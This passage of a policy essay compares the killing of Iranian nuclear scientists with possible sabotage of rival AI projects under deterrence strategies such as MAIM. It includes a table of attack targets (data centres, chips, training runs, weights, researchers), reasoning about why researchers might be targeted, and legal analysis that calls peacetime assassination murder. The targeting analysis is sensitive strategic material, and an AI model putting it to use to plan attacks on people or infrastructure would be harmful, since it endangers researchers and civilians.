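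Iranian scientists were dying violently in the same years, and whoever was responsible may have targeted the machines and the people at the same time. Tobey (2020) writes that news media had reported killings since 2007, three years before Stuxnet became public, but warns that some of the reports were probably inaccurate. Those dates don't fit the account in Discover's *Killing The Dr. Evils of Iran*, a commentary from the time, which described a transition from "breaking the hardware to killing the brains behind the hardware".

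Israel did not claim these killings. In November 2020, attackers shot dead Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the programme's best-known scientist, near Tehran. Israel did not claim that killing either, but according to War on the Rocks, its involvement is hardly in doubt. In *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, Jordan and Whitlark count ten Iranian nuclear scientists killed between 2007 and the war of June 2025.

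On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran and immediately took responsibility. It bombed nuclear facilities, air defences and energy infrastructure, and killed scientists in the same operation. Jordan and Whitlark count 14 or more dead scientists. *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (Frazier 2025) gives nine in one passage and at least ten in another. One of the dead, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, had survived a car bomb in 2010. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later.

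War resumed in 2026. According to EurAsian Times' *11 U.S. Nuclear & Aerospace Scientists Dead or Missing* (2026), scientists were again among the main targets of Israeli air strikes, along with Iran's political and military leaders. If this is accurate, a campaign to stop Iran from enriching uranium had expanded to target the country's leaders.

The case for killing scientists is that they are part of the capability. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12 Day War* argues that the killings deprived Iran of expertise and management experience that are hard to replace. One Iranian official claimed that hundreds of others could take over, but the president of a Tehran university that lost five scientists admitted that closing the gap would take time.

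Jordan and Whitlark doubt that such killings can end a programme. Thousands of other people may work in it, and the deaths can increase public support for the government and lead it to try harder. By early 2025, after years of sabotage and assassinations, Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The attacks may have slowed Iran's progress, but they clearly had not stopped it.

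Treating a person as a piece of equipment is also a problem because a scientist, unlike a centrifuge, has colleagues and students who know much of the same physics. Jordan and Whitlark describe the experts killed in June 2025 as potential successors to Fakhrizadeh. Killing one scientist can therefore add others to the list of targets.

The targets can also include suppliers. Jordan and Whitlark report the allegation that in 1980 Israel's intelligence service bombed the home and company of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, to warn Europeans against helping Iraq's nuclear project.

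### What is the centrifuge of an AI project?

Centrifuges are difficult to make, and a uranium enrichment plant is useless without them. An AI project has no single part quite like that.

| Part of the project | Why an attacker might choose it | How the project might recover | Who else could suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | It costs billions and is hard to hide | The owner rebuilds it or moves the work | Staff, neighbours and other customers |
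| Chip supply | Few companies can make the best chips | Existing chips keep working | Every industry that buys the chips |
| Training run | An interruption costs time | The developer returns to a saved version | Few people, if the damage stays there |
| Model weights | They contain the finished model | The developer restores a copy | Few people, if the damage stays there |
| Researchers | Few people have their experience | Colleagues and students continue | The researchers and their families |

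The two parts that an attacker could damage with the least harm to others are also the easiest to restore. Chips are the closest equivalent to centrifuges, but the data centres that house them may also serve banks and hospitals. These limits make the researchers a tempting target for a state that has tried everything else. The Hoover Institution (2026) lists elite engineers and data scientists among the constraints on AI development and estimates that there are only hundreds of them. Frazier writes that about 200 researchers were behind DeepSeek's progress.

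Delaney lists actions China might take, ranked by severity, drawing on *Superintelligence Strategy* and his own thinking. He does not recommend any of them. He ranks "frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers" as more severe than covert sabotage of data centres, which could include blowing them up, but less severe than missile strikes. A government that shared this ranking would start killing researchers before it fired a missile.

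The trigger for sabotage is a recursion, which begins when AI systems can do the research themselves and human researchers matter least to the project. Killing researchers would delay the project most before it crossed that red line, while people still did the work. An attacker who sees researchers as the bottleneck therefore has a reason to act early, on weaker evidence.

A state could deprive a rival's AI project of its few important experts without violence. Sam Altman has claimed that Meta offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, as Frazier notes. A government with that kind of money could hire the rival's researchers, or offer them visas, and their knowledge would leave the project with them.

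### What the law permits

The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments claim a right to act against an imminent attack, but MAIM could require action months or years earlier, against a capability that the rival might never use. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor that it believed would produce nuclear weapons. The Council is unlikely to authorise an attack on a Chinese or American project, since both countries hold vetoes.

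Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. They may be right, but a state that used this argument would give its rivals the same excuse to attack its data centres. The rules are less settled for covert operations. Spying alone is not generally a use of force, while a cyberattack that destroys machines probably is, and lawyers would disagree about one that only spoiled a training run.

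Once an armed conflict has begun, the *rule of distinction* requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software could be a lawful target, but the attacker would still have to avoid civilian harm that was excessive compared with the expected military advantage. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles have already hit data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business.

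Researchers are civilians unless they belong to the armed forces, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross generally regards weapons research as too indirect to count. Frazier thinks AI experts' status is less clear, because scientists who work for or with the armed forces may be combatants under American military guidance, and many AI companies have military customers. But improving a general-purpose model that an army also uses seems even further from the fighting than designing a missile. Physics World warns that killing scientists for their expertise alone erodes the distinction between civilians and the military, and asks what would then protect AI researchers in Silicon Valley.

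All of this concerns wartime, but MAIM is supposed to operate in peacetime. The law of war then provides no legal basis for killing, so assassinating a foreign researcher is murder.

### Proposals to keep the sabotage limited

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss red lines, link sabotage to particular activities, and explain in advance which steps would follow. Inspectors could use AI to help check data centres, and other technology could verify where chips are. These measures would make the trigger and target for sabotage more precise, and a state with reliable inspection reports would be less likely to attack on a rumour.

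MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A foreign government can see a chip factory more easily than it can judge whether an AI system is doing research unaided. But that line would also stop projects that were never going to produce anything dangerous.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes building AI data centres far from cities and distinguishing dangerous projects from centres that only serve consumers. This would save lives in an attack, but much of the infrastructure is already near cities. According to Defense.info, northern Virginia has more than 300 data centres, a short drive from the Pentagon and CIA headquarters. Remote sites would also not protect researchers, who could be attacked at home.

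Governments could agree separately never to target researchers. That rule would be much easier to write than a definition of recursion, and people would notice a killing sooner than a corrupted training run. But years can pass without anyone admitting responsibility, as the killings of nuclear scientists in Iran show.

Mazarr prefers a formal promise not to attack at all. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so neither side would face a single moment when it had to strike or lose. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive disruption, rather than try to restrict the pace of progress.

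The two approaches imply opposite security policies. MAIM works only if projects remain visible and vulnerable, and Delaney notes that its supporters might therefore choose not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. Weak security would keep the mildest forms of sabotage available, but would also make the model easier to steal. Mazarr would disperse and protect the data centres. If progress is gradual, as he expects, a rival would have little reason to attack them. Otherwise, a frightened government could no longer use the milder forms of sabotage, and would have to choose between giving up, firing missiles and going after the researchers.
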